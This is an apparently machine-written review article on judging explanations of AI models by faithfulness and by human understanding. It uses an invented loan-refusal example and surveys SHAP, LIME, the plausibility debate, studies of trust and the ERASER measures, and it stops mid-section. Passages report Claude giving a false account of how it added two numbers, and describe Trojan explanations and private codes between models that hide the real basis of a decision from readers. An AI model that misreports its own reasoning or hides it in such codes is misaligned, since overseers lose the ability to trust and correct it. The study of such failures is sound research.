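# Faithfulness and human understanding as standards for judging explanations of AI models

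## Explanations of AI models and two ways to judge them

An explanation of an AI model describes, in terms a person can follow, how the model works or why it gave a particular output. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that develops methods for producing these explanations, judge them by two standards. The first is faithfulness, which many papers call fidelity, and it is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. The second is human understanding, which is what a reader comes to understand about the model from the explanation. An explanation can do well by one standard and badly by the other, and researchers disagree about whether faithfulness alone is enough.

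An explanation can cover a whole model or a single output. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) calls these global and local explanations, and its example of a local one is the reasons for rejecting a particular loan application. Research has concentrated on local explanations. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method, and most of the methods explained single outputs.

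### Why a model's makers cannot read off its reasons

An AI model is a mathematical function that takes in numbers describing a case and returns an output, such as a risk score, a diagnosis or the next word of a sentence. Developers choose a general form with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and run a training procedure that adjusts them until the outputs fit a large stock of past examples, rather than writing the model's rules by hand. For example, a sample refusal letter in *Appendix C to Part 1002* of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's lending rules describes a credit scoring system that gives points to each item of information in an application, based on analyses of how large numbers of earlier customers repaid.

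A points table can fit on one page, and anyone who reads it can see why an applicant fell short. But as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, lenders have also begun to use black-box models. A black-box model returns an output without readable reasons. Its makers can often inspect every parameter, but no single parameter corresponds to a reason. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) describe models whose internal state consists of millions of interlinked variables, and they think it is extremely hard to convey that state to laypeople in a form they could reason with.

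Experts also have trouble understanding AI models, especially large language models, which generate text a word at a time. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a report from Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, such a model performs billions of computations for every word it writes, and the strategies it learns in training are inscrutable to its developers. Anthropic's researchers traced a fraction of the total computation, and they needed a few hours to make sense of the result, even for prompts of only tens of words.

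A very simple model can serve as its own explanation. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) argues that to explain a complex model, people need a second, simpler model that approximates it. Such explanations are post-hoc, meaning that someone produces them for a model that already exists.

### One refused loan, explained four ways

Suppose a bank's model takes in three facts about an applicant: whether she has missed payments on earlier debts, whether her debt is high for her income, and whether she has been in her job for only a short time. (All three appear, in slightly different words, on the CFPB's checklist of common reasons for refusal.) The model returns a risk score between 0 and 100, and the bank refuses anyone who scores 50 or more. An applicant with none of these problems scores 10. Missed payments alone raise the score to 40 and high debt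 alone raises it to 20, but the two together raise it to 70, because the model adds an extra 20 points when both are present. Time in the job doesn't affect the score, because training gave it no weight.

The applicant has all three marks against her and scores 70. The bank refuses her, and she asks why. These numbers are invented. A real lender's model would have too many inputs for anyone to describe its behaviour in a paragraph, so the bank would need a method for explaining the refusal to her.

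An explanation of a model's output can use feature attribution, which scores each input by its importance to that output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered versions of the case being explained and collects the model's output for each. It then fits a simple model to those outputs, typically a weighted sum of a few inputs, and gives the most weight to the versions nearest the original. SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, uses Shapley values from game theory. An input's score is the change in the prediction when that input is added, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added.

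In the loan example, missed payments add 30 points if they come before high debt and 50 if they come after it, so their score is the average, 40. High debt adds 10 or 30, so its score is 20. Time in the job scores zero. These scores and the starting 10 add up to 70. (SHAP itself starts from the model's average prediction instead of a spotless applicant, but the averaging works the same way.) Missed payments and high debt together add 20 points beyond their separate effects, and SHAP splits these evenly between them. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that present a prediction as a sum of separate effects, only this one meets three conditions: the scores add up to the prediction, an absent input scores zero, and an input's score never falls when a change to the model leaves its contribution the same or larger.

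The bank could also leave out the numbers and give a rationale, which is a part of the input offered as the basis for the output. Here that would be "missed payments and high debt". Researchers often get rationales by keeping only the few inputs with the highest attribution scores, as Shanklin and colleagues note. The cut-off matters because a letter with room for one reason would cite only missed payments, which on their own would have left the applicant at 40 and got her the loan.

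A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have changed the output. Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. This explanation describes how the decision depended on facts about the applicant, not how the model works internally. One decision can have several counterfactual explanations. In the invented case, the applicant would have got the loan either if she had missed no payments (a score of 20) or if her debt had been lower (a score of 40). Wachter and colleagues would choose between these explanations partly by which facts a person can change. The applicant can pay down her debt but cannot undo the missed payments.

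Finally, a bank might give the application to a language model, ask it for a decision, and then ask it for its reasons. The answer is a self-explanation, the model's own account in words. Suppose this model, too, reached its decision from the missed payments and the debt alone. Its answer could still read like a loan officer's letter, with a line about the applicant's four months in her job, because such letters usually contain a line like that. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a language model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how that process went. In 2025, Anthropic found a simple case in which a model's explanation didn't match its computation. Claude added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one of which estimated the rough size of the sum while the other worked out its last digit. When the researchers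 asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

### An accurate answer and a clear one

An explanation can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose the bank sends the applicant a printout of its model, with every parameter and every operation that led from her application to her score. The printout is completely accurate, but if the model is large, she will learn nothing from it. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that an explanation can often be completely faithful only if it is a complete description of the model, and that nobody can reasonably expect a user to follow a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of inputs contribute. A shorter explanation is not necessarily easier to understand. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses systems in which one model describes another model's internal activity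 in words and a third model reconstructs the activity from those words. The describing and reconstructing models could end up using a private code that allows successful reconstruction but is gibberish to a human reader.

In the other bad answer, the bank writes that it refused her because she has not been in her job long enough. She understands this at once, and it sounds like something banks care about, but it is false because her time in the job had no effect on the score. If she waits a year and applies again with the same debts and the same record, she will score 70 again. The CFPB's rules forbid a lender from ticking the closest reason on the form when that reason is not the factor it used.

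The applicant cannot detect the error by reading the letter. An expert may not be able to either, because an explanation can look wrong even when it describes the model correctly. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was correct on 94% of the test messages. LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. But "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group, so the model had learned to rely on it. A reader who rejected the explanation as implausible would have missed the best evidence that the model was unreliable.

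LIME is designed to balance faithfulness and human understanding. It looks for the simple model with the lowest total of two penalties, one for departing from the original model's outputs near the case being explained and one for complexity, such as the number of inputs with a nonzero weight. This is a sensible design, but the number of inputs measures an explanation's length, and finding out whether people understand it requires testing it with them.

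### Tests with people and tests without them

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort the tests into three levels, by who takes part and what they do. At the most demanding level, called application-grounded, the intended users do the real task. A bank might give its loan officers real files, with and without explanations, and count how many wrongful refusals they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that the comparison should include explanations written by people, since a method that helps less than those is not much of an advance. These experiments are slow and expensive, and experts' time is hard to get.

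Human-grounded tests still use people but simplify the task so that lay participants can do it. Researchers may show participants an explanation and a new applicant and ask them to predict the model's decision, which measures simulatability. They may ask what would have to change for the model to decide differently. Or they may show two explanations side by side and ask which is better. The prediction task measures whether participants learned something about the model, but the side-by-side comparison measures only which explanation they prefer, and they might well prefer the false sentence about the applicant's job.

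The remaining level, functionally-grounded evaluation, involves no people. A researcher computes a formal proxy for an explanation's quality, for example by deleting the input that the explanation ranks highest and measuring how far the model's score falls. Automated measures of faithfulness belong to this level. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such tests most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model or explanation, but they also accept them when a method is immature or human experiments would be unethical.

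Most researchers have not waited for that validation. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, surveyed the literature and found that 56% of papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 11% included a user study. The survey left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) could identify only 128 papers out of 18,254, or 0.7%, that tested explanations on people. They searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "user evaluation", so they will have missed user studies not mentioned there, and the true share is probably higher. Nauta and colleagues reviewed papers from twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020 and put the share with user studies at 22%.

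Nauta and colleagues report a reasonable argument for evaluating explanations without people: user studies favour simple explanations close to what participants already expect, and so penalise methods that reflect the model more accurately. Studies with people can also neglect faithfulness. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) tested explanations of why a review looked fake and measured how good people found them, but did not check their faithfulness. The criticism that the field cares only about faithfulness does not fully apply to earlier years, because more papers in Nauta and colleagues' sample scored agreement with people's prior beliefs than scored correctness.

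Still, the usual practice of scoring explanations without people assumes that a more accurate explanation gives people a better understanding. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested this assumption with 200 participants. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, a study of how people explain driving, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) object that much research uses faithfulness as its only objective measure, although people differ in which causes, goals or alternatives they value in an explanation. They add that the usual measures cannot show whether people would give such explanations themselves. Tim Miller, whose work *XALIGN* (2026) summarises, had earlier argued that human explanations are selective and social and usually answer why one thing happened instead of another, while researchers have often aimed at complete accounts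 of the model.

Any sensible test of faithfulness would reject the sentence about the refused applicant's job. But it is true of the model that her missed payments counted most, and that either less debt or a clean payment record would have got her the loan. She may care most about the debt, because she can do something about it, while an auditor may want the full set of scores. If asked why the bank said no, a friend of hers might answer that it wanted to be sure of getting its money back, a purpose that none of the four explanations mentions. If several explanations are accurate but people get much more from some than from others, is faithfulness enough to judge them by, and if not, what else should count?

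## Faithful explanations and plausible explanations

The bank's sentence about the applicant's job misdescribes the bank's model, but she would probably believe it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines an explanation's plausibility as how convincing it is to humans, and its faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. "Reasoning process" here means whatever computation leads from the input to the output, whether or not it resembles human reasoning.

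Researchers measure plausibility by asking people to rate explanations, or by asking them to mark the parts of the input they would rely on themselves and checking how closely the explanation agrees. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes agreement with such markings as a common stand-in for plausibility. The result depends on whom researchers ask. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that an explanation full of medical terms may convince a layperson even though a doctor would spot flawed reasoning in it. On subjective questions, such as whether a post counts as hate speech, people give different reasons for the same verdict, so no single human explanation can serve as the standard.

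Developers can easily build a system whose explanations are plausible but not faithful. Suppose they train one model to explain another, using human-written explanations as training examples. It will learn to write what people write, but nothing in its training ties the text to the other model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg think confusing the two properties is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to reflect the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case of all in this situation.

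They conclude that people's opinions of an explanation should not be used to test its faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also rule out testing whether people do their task better with the explanation than without it, although that seems more objective. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the model more when the highlights looked sensible, and so make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

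### What tests of faithfulness assume

Nobody has a record of a model's true reasoning to check an explanation against. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests of faithfulness rely instead on three assumptions, which usually go unstated. They describe these assumptions but don't endorse them, and each one has counterexamples.

The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Heat maps, which colour each word or image region by its importance, depend on this assumption, as do tests that delete the top-ranked inputs. The assumption fails for the bank's model because missed payments add more points when debt is high, so no single number can describe their contribution. It can fail more thoroughly for language models. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites evidence that these models may still predict a text's sentiment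 after researchers have removed every word that expresses sentiment.

According to the prediction assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method that gives different reasons for two nearly identical cases with the same outcome would be unfaithful by this standard. But suppose another bank's model considers only missed payments for applicants who have been in their jobs for less than a year, and only debt for those who have been there longer. The bank refuses two applicants with missed payments and high debt, one after eleven months in the job and the other after thirteen. A faithful method should give them different reasons, but a test based on the prediction assumption would give it a lower score for doing so. The assumption also fails in the other direction, since removing a comma can change a language model's output.

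The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models whose predictions always match. An explanation is also unfaithful if someone who uses it to make decisions reaches different decisions from the model's.

### Same outputs, different workings

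Suppose the bank replaces its model with a table. Each of the three facts about an applicant is either true or false, so the table has eight rows, one for each combination. The computer finds the applicant's row and returns the score in it. This score always matches the original model's, but the original calculates it by adding up points. The original gives time in the job no weight, while the computer needs that fact to find the right row, even though rows that differ only in time in the job hold the same score.

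The bank now tells an applicant that her time in the job played no part in its decision. This explanation is faithful to the table's behaviour, because changing her time in the job never changes the score, but it is false as an account of the process, because the computer used that fact while calculating the score. SHAP would give both models the same attribution scores, since it works only from inputs and outputs.

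Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as accuracy about the model's process, but many of the tests they describe can check only its behaviour. The difference matters for cases that nobody has compared. If an applicant leaves the question about her job blank, the original model can still add up her points, but the table has no row for her. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs an accurate account of the model's behaviour, and an engineer who wants to know how the system will fail also needs an account of its process.

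The difference also affects how to interpret the experiments. Jacovi and Goldberg describe work by Wiegreffe and Pinter, who trained models to mimic an original model's predictions while yielding different explanations. If models that make the same predictions must work the same way, as the model assumption holds, this result discredits the method that produced the explanations. If the assumption is false, the models may work differently, and both explanations could be right.

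### Why faithfulness is a matter of degree

The assumptions are so hard to satisfy that researchers can nearly always find a case in which a given method is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider looking for such cases unproductive, because an explanation only approximates the model's reasoning. It therefore loses information and, for some inputs, will differ from what the model does. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is and in which cases.

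The refused applicant's SHAP scores can show what a grade might look like. They describe only her case, but suppose someone uses them as a formula for everybody: start at 10, add 40 for missed payments and add 20 for high debt. The formula gives the right score to people with both problems and to people with neither. It gives someone with high debt alone 30 instead of 20, which doesn't change the decision. It gives someone with missed payments alone 50 instead of 40, and so refuses a person the bank would lend to. Across all eight possible applicants, the formula gets half of the scores and three quarters of the decisions right, and a user who knows which applicants it gets wrong can rely on it for the others.

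Jacovi and Goldberg suggest grading faithfulness by model and task (a method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering) or by region of the input space. They leave defining a formal measure to others.

*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) argues that methods such as SHAP are not wrong when someone designs a model to make the methods' output misleading. People want simple explanations, but models can be arbitrarily complex, so each method describes one aspect of a model and neglects others. The paper recommends using several methods. This defence is fair, but it only helps readers who know which aspect each method describes.

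### Four answers to one applicant

The bank could tell the applicant that missed payments and high debt together led to the refusal. This explanation is faithful, and a loan officer would find it plausible.

It could also tell her that her four months in the job made no difference. This is just as faithful, but a loan officer may well not believe it, since lenders often care about time in a job. An officer who rejected it for that reason would not learn that the model doesn't use something the bank may want it to consider.

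The plausible and unfaithful answer is the familiar one, that she has not been in her job long enough.

Finally, the bank could tell her that it refused her because she applied on a Tuesday. This explanation is unfaithful, because the day is not one of the model's inputs, and it is also implausible. It would probably do less harm than the answer about her job, because she would complain. A plausibility score would wrongly rank the answer about her job above both this one and the true statement that her job made no difference.

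### The case against plausibility as a criterion

Plausibility is nonetheless a popular criterion. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), where XAI means explainable AI, notes that 68 of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation in Nauta and colleagues' review used plausibility. Its main objection is that these papers compare explanations with the wrong thing. If a model classifies tumours, a doctor's diagnosis is a sensible standard for its output. But an explanation of the model is about how it reached that output, and it may not have done so the way a doctor would.

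Freiesleben and König give reasons to expect models' concepts to differ from people's. People share concepts partly because they have to talk to one another, which most models don't have to do in training. A model with a single narrow task can often perform it using shortcuts. Researchers have found units in neural networks that become active when, say, a bird's wing is in the picture. Disabling such a unit may hardly change the network's predictions, so its activity alone doesn't show that the network recognises birds by their wings.

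Developers can raise a plausibility score in two ways. They can keep the explanation method fixed and train the model until its explanations look more human, in which case the model may learn to use the features that people use. Or they can keep the model fixed and choose the method whose output looks most human, which doesn't improve the model. Even training the model does not guarantee more faithful explanations. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested several such training methods on image models that could exploit a shortcut. Two improved plausibility more consistently than faithfulness, and another could make models more robust to changes in the shortcut while making their explanations less faithful.

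Freiesleben and König think that the field has confused explaining a decision, which means giving the actual reasons for it, with justifying it, which means giving good reasons. They grant that people often justify what they do and may not know their real reasons, but they see no grounds for accepting the same from explanations of AI. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, add that the explainer may want to persuade readers, but readers want to understand the decision rather than be persuaded of it, especially if it is wrong.

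Plausible explanations do the most harm when the model's prediction is wrong. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* calls such explanations misleading, and reports a test of 16 explanation methods on models that graded brain tumours from scans. The methods with higher average plausibility also produced a larger share of misleading explanations. This is roughly what one would expect, since a method that makes all explanations more plausible also makes explanations of errors more plausible. The methods also differed in faithfulness, so the test cannot show whether the pattern would hold among highly faithful methods.

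The same paper proves a limit on how much plausible explanations can help a person working with a model. Suppose a doctor either adopts the model's answer or decides alone, and is more likely to adopt it when the explanation is plausible. If explanations are equally plausible whether the model is right or wrong, the pair's accuracy is a weighted average of their separate accuracies, so it can't exceed the better of the two. If the model is right 90% of the time, and the doctor is right 80% of the time and adopts 70% of the model's answers, together they are right 87% of the time (0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80), so the hospital would do better using the model alone.

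Now suppose the doctor adopts 95% of the model's right answers and only 30% of its wrong ones. If the doctor's errors are unrelated to the model's, the pair reaches about 95% accuracy. Plausibility is therefore useful when explanations of right predictions are more plausible than explanations of wrong ones. In earlier tests on two medical imaging tasks, the same researchers had found no statistical difference in plausibility between the two.

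### Does the reply defend plausibility or clarity?

Defenders of plausibility can answer that an explanation nobody understands explains nothing. There is evidence that faithful explanations often have this problem. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that users found technical explanations unintelligible even when they were correct. One user asked for "concrete examples, not theoretical explanations", and others wanted explanations that related to care rather than technical principles. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations, keeps plausibility among its criteria on the grounds that it makes explanations easier to accept and interpret.

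The critics object to ease of acceptance because an explanation of a bad decision should not be easy to accept. Ease of interpretation is a better reason to want plausibility, but it supports clarity instead, and an explanation can be clear without being plausible. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* gives an example in which a model labels a picture "bee" and the heat map covers a flower. A reader may not know what to make of the coloured patch. If the explanation adds in words that the patch marks the flower, the reader understands that the model is relying on the flower, and that this is a poor way to recognise a bee. The added words make the explanation clearer but no more plausible. In the loan case, the statement about the applicant's four months in the job is equally clear and equally hard to believe.

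The paper grants that plausible features are enough for understanding if the explanation is already reasonably faithful. Familiar features save the reader work because the reader already knows how they bear on the conclusion. But a bank can get most of this benefit by choosing a faithful explanation in terms the applicant knows.

An explanation cannot always be both faithful and clear. If Freiesleben and König are right that models need not use human concepts, some models may have no accurate description in familiar terms. Their developers would then have to choose between an explanation that few people can follow and one that is only roughly faithful. Having to make that choice is no reason to reward an explanation for agreeing with what people already think.

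### Experiments on trust

Experiments can test whether plausibility invites misplaced trust. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors to imagine advising an organisation on whether to recommend various image models. The three tasks were telling male from female monarch butterflies, telling monarchs from viceroys (a similar species), and telling two lung conditions apart in chest x-rays. Each explanation consisted of a heat map covering either the relevant part of the image or an irrelevant part, and a faithfulness score that was either very high or very low. Participants answered on a five-point scale from "reject" (−2) to "recommend" (2). The doctors were the experts in the x-ray task but the laypeople in telling the butterflies' sexes apart, which the researchers taught only to the students.

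Han and colleagues conclude that experts judge a map by whether it agrees with what they know and that laypeople judge it by its faithfulness. The evidence about experts is strong. In the x-ray task, a map over the correct part of the lung raised the doctors' trust by 1.81 points when the faithfulness score was high and by 1.11 points when it was low. One doctor judged the maps by "whether the model looked at the relevant anatomy".

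The evidence about laypeople is much weaker. For them, only one of four comparisons between high and low faithfulness scores was statistically significant, a difference of 0.8 points in the task on the butterflies' sexes. With 36 tests, the threshold for significance was about 0.0014, which the paper misprints as 0.0001. In the x-ray task, when the map was in the right place, a high faithfulness score raised the students' trust by 0.32 points and the doctors' by 0.82, though neither result met the threshold. The researchers made up the scores and gave them to participants as numbers, so the study does not show that anyone can recognise a faithful explanation without being told.

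*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* reanalyses a study in which doctors also agreed more with a model when they found its explanations plausible. Thirty-five neurosurgeons graded brain tumours from scans, saw the model's grade and a heat map, and then gave a final grade. They also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the map matched their own judgement. The average rating was 6.45 when the final grade agreed with the model's and 3.82 when it did not. But a surgeon who had chosen the same grade before seeing the model's was probably already looking at the part of the scan that the map highlighted, so persuasion may not explain all of this difference.

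In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) compared human and machine explanations. They asked 40 people to answer questions about short passages and highlight the words that explained their answers. Another 136 people then judged whether answers to such questions were correct. They saw human highlights, highlights from one of two attribution methods, written explanations, or no explanation. The researchers told them that everything came from an AI. The human highlights explained people's own answers, so they contained no information about the model.

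Participants nevertheless found the human highlights more helpful than the machine ones, by 1.2 points on a five-point scale in one comparison. But the human highlights did not make them better at judging the answers. They were right 72% of the time with human highlights, 79% with no explanation, and 81% with highlights from a method called integrated gradients, which they rated much less helpful. These differences were not statistically significant. People who trusted the AI more did worse (a correlation of −0.38), partly because half of the answers in the study were wrong, so being suspicious helped. In ordinary use, with a model that is usually right, the same suspicion could make people less accurate. Still, participants accepted 48% of the wrong answers, and highlights that looked helpful did not measurably reduce this.

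Later studies have looked at explanations written by language models. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible people found answers to 100 everyday questions when shown a model's argument for the answer, against it, or both. An argument in favour raised the rating of wrong answers by almost half a point out of five, and an argument against lowered the rating of right answers by more than a point. People rated the answers rather than the explanations, but the results show that fluent text can change what people find plausible, even on matters of common sense.

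In a study of more than 200 people, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026, *When AI Persuades*) found that participants trusted wrong answers with a persuasive explanation nearly as much as right answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) studied people who could not check a language model's answer themselves. They saw the model's reasoning text, a summary of that text or an explanation written afterwards, and any of these could make them worse at spotting wrong answers. An explanation that gave the points for and against the answer produced the least false trust.

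*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) studied models that report which human-named concepts they have detected in an input. Experts who did not correct these concepts followed the model 81% of the time, although it was right only 70% of the time. Seeing the concepts made laypeople agree with the model more often, but it also made them more accurate.

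### True to the story the reader takes from it

Jacovi and Goldberg came to think that faithfulness, as researchers used the term, was incomplete. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, they discuss language models that work in two stages. A selector picks out some words of a text, and a predictor makes a decision from only those words. Researchers accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor received nothing else.

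This guarantees less than it seems to, because the selector could determine the answer itself and encode it in its choice of words. For instance, it could pick words from the start of a review when the answer is "positive" and from the end when it is "negative". A reader would study the meaning of the words, which would be irrelevant. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. To test whether such a code was possible in practice, they trained a separate classifier to predict a model's decisions from the positions of the selected words alone. For one model of film reviews, the classifier was right 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. They acknowledge that this does not prove that the predictor used the positions, but nothing in the training prevented it from doing so.

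In another failure, the words mean what they seem to mean but played no part in the original choice. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a review by someone who enjoyed a film about the history of Iran but was disappointed that it was so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it classifies this one as negative. But it passes only "disappointed" to the predictor. That word seems a plausible reason for the classification and leads the predictor to the same answer.

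A lender could do the same. Suppose a bank's selector reads the whole application, including the postcode, but forwards only the missed payments to a predictor, which refuses the loan. The bank tells the applicant that its decision was based on her missed payments. This explanation is faithful by the accepted standard, since the predictor received nothing else. She will naturally conclude that anyone with the same payment record would also have been refused. But the selector might have forwarded something more favourable for an applicant from another district.

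Jacovi and Goldberg trace these failures to the way people explain behaviour, which is both to describe a chain of causes and to attribute an intent to whoever or whatever produced it. Readers attribute intent even when an explanation describes only causes. Someone who sees highlighted words may suppose that the model summarised the text and then decided, or that it decided and then picked out supporting evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg call a faithful explanation "aligned" if the model and the explanation method behave as readers suppose.

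They propose reversing the order. The predictor first decides from the full text, the selector then picks out some words, and a final check confirms that the predictor would make the same decision from those words alone. Readers can then safely treat those words as sufficient evidence for the decision. In the original loan example, this check would reject a letter that cited only missed payments, because missed payments alone would not have led to a refusal.

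Even this design works only for a reader who takes the words as sufficient evidence and nothing more. If the predictor also used the postcode, the missed payments and the debt might still pass the check, and an applicant who took them for the whole reason would be wrong. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) adds that alignment applies to interpretations, not to raw evidence. The SHAP scores of 40, 20 and 0 have no meaning for the applicant until someone interprets them, and she might read them as the points she would save by fixing each problem. In her case that would be wrong, because clearing the debt would take off 30 points.

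Alignment therefore depends on what the reader takes the explanation to mean, as well as on the model and the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg expect this interpretation to vary with the task and the use. An auditor who knows how the bank's method works might correctly interpret a letter that misleads the applicant. Alignment is still different from plausibility, because the applicant may understand a letter perfectly and think the bank's reasons absurd. She also doesn't have to judge whether the letter matches the model, which she cannot do. But a bank that wants its letters to meet this standard has to ask applicants what they think the letters mean.

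## How faithfulness is measured, and why the measures disagree

Researchers usually score faithfulness by changing the input, recording how the model's output changes, and checking whether that change fits the explanation. Measures based on this idea often rank the same explanations differently.

### Two measures for rationales

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven datasets of texts in which people had marked the passages that support the correct answer. It also proposed two measures of how faithful a rationale is. In the formulas below, s(x) is the model's score for its chosen output given the whole input x, and R is the rationale.

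sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

Sufficiency is how much the model's score drops when it is given only the rationale. A low value is good, because it means the rationale supports the output almost as well as the whole input does. Comprehensiveness is how much the score drops when only the rationale is deleted from the input, so a high value is good. A negative comprehensiveness value would mean that the model became more confident when the supposed reasons for its output were removed.

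In the earlier loan example, the applicant's score is 70. It would be 40 with missed payments alone and 20 with high debt alone, and time in the job has no effect. The rationale "missed payments" gets 30 on sufficiency and 50 on comprehensiveness, "high debt" gets 50 and 30, and "short time in the job" gets 60 and 0. On both measures, missed payments rank first and the false reason, short time in the job, ranks last.

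The two measures had to agree about missed payments and debt, because only those two inputs affect the score. Deleting one leaves the other on its own, so both measures use the same numbers. With a third active input, they can disagree. Suppose another bank's model gives scores between 0 and 1, and an applicant with missed payments, debt and a short time in the job scores 0.9. Missed payments give 0.6 with or without a short time in the job. Debt gives 0.2 alone and 0.7 with a short time in the job.

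| Rationale | Score with only this | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without this | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| High debt | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

"Missed payments" ranks first on sufficiency, and "high debt" ranks first on comprehensiveness. Both results are correct. Missed payments alone raise the applicant's score more than either of her other problems does alone, but if they are removed, the other two keep her score nearly as high. High debt alone raises her score only a little, but removing it lowers her score the most. If the bank refuses anyone who scores 0.65 or more, she would get the loan if she cleared her debt, but not if she only had a clean payment record.

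Reversals like this also occur with real models. DeYoung and colleagues compared several ways of scoring the words in a text. One used attention, the weights a language model computes when it combines information from different words. Another used gradients, which describe how much the output would change if each word's numerical representation changed slightly. In five of the seven datasets, gradients did better on comprehensiveness and attention did better on sufficiency. For film reviews, gradients scored 0.142 on comprehensiveness and attention scored 0.129. On sufficiency, where lower is better, gradients scored 0.112 and attention scored 0.097.

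Those gaps are small and may partly be noise. More importantly, LIME beat both attention and gradients on both measures in six of the seven datasets. Attention came closest to the passages people had marked in five of them, so agreement with people was again a poor guide to faithfulness.

### Infidelity

To apply sufficiency and comprehensiveness to attribution scores, a researcher first has to turn the scores into a rationale with a cut-off, which discards their sizes. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps them. Shanklin and colleagues write it as follows:

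infidelity = average over I of ( φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )²

Here φ is the list of attribution scores and I is a change to the input, drawn at random from a distribution the researcher chooses. The product φ · I is the drop in the model's score that the attributions predict for that change, and the part in square brackets is the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better.

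The first bank's SHAP scores were 40 for missed payments and 20 for debt. A rival explanation scores each problem by the points the applicant would save by fixing it alone, which gives 50 and 30. If the researcher deletes one problem at a time, the rival's scores match every drop exactly, so its infidelity is 0. The SHAP scores are off by 10 points each time, so their infidelity is 100.

Now suppose the researcher also deletes both problems together, as often as each one alone. The score falls by 60, which SHAP predicts correctly, while the rival predicts 80. SHAP's infidelity is now about 67 and the rival's is about 133. The ranking has reversed because the researcher tested a different set of changes, even though the model, the explanations and the formula are the same.

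The choice of measure can also favour a particular method. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) note in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that the way LIME fits its simple model makes its explanations optimal by a version of the infidelity measure. Using that measure to compare methods gives LIME an advantage over those built on other principles.

### Deletion curves

Researchers who work with images often delete pixels one after another, in the order of their attribution scores, and plot the model's score as it falls. The curve should fall steeply if the most important pixels really do come first. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, give the usual summary, the area over the perturbation curve:

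AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × the sum, for k from 1 to L, of [ s(x) − s(x after k deletions) ]

L is the number of deletions, and researchers average the result over all the images. They can also delete the least important pixels first, and a good explanation should then produce a slow fall and a low value. A related measure starts from a blurred image and restores the most important pixels first.

DeYoung and colleagues use the same idea to avoid depending on one cut-off. They delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the drops. For sufficiency, they also average over the same percentages.

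### What deletion does to the input

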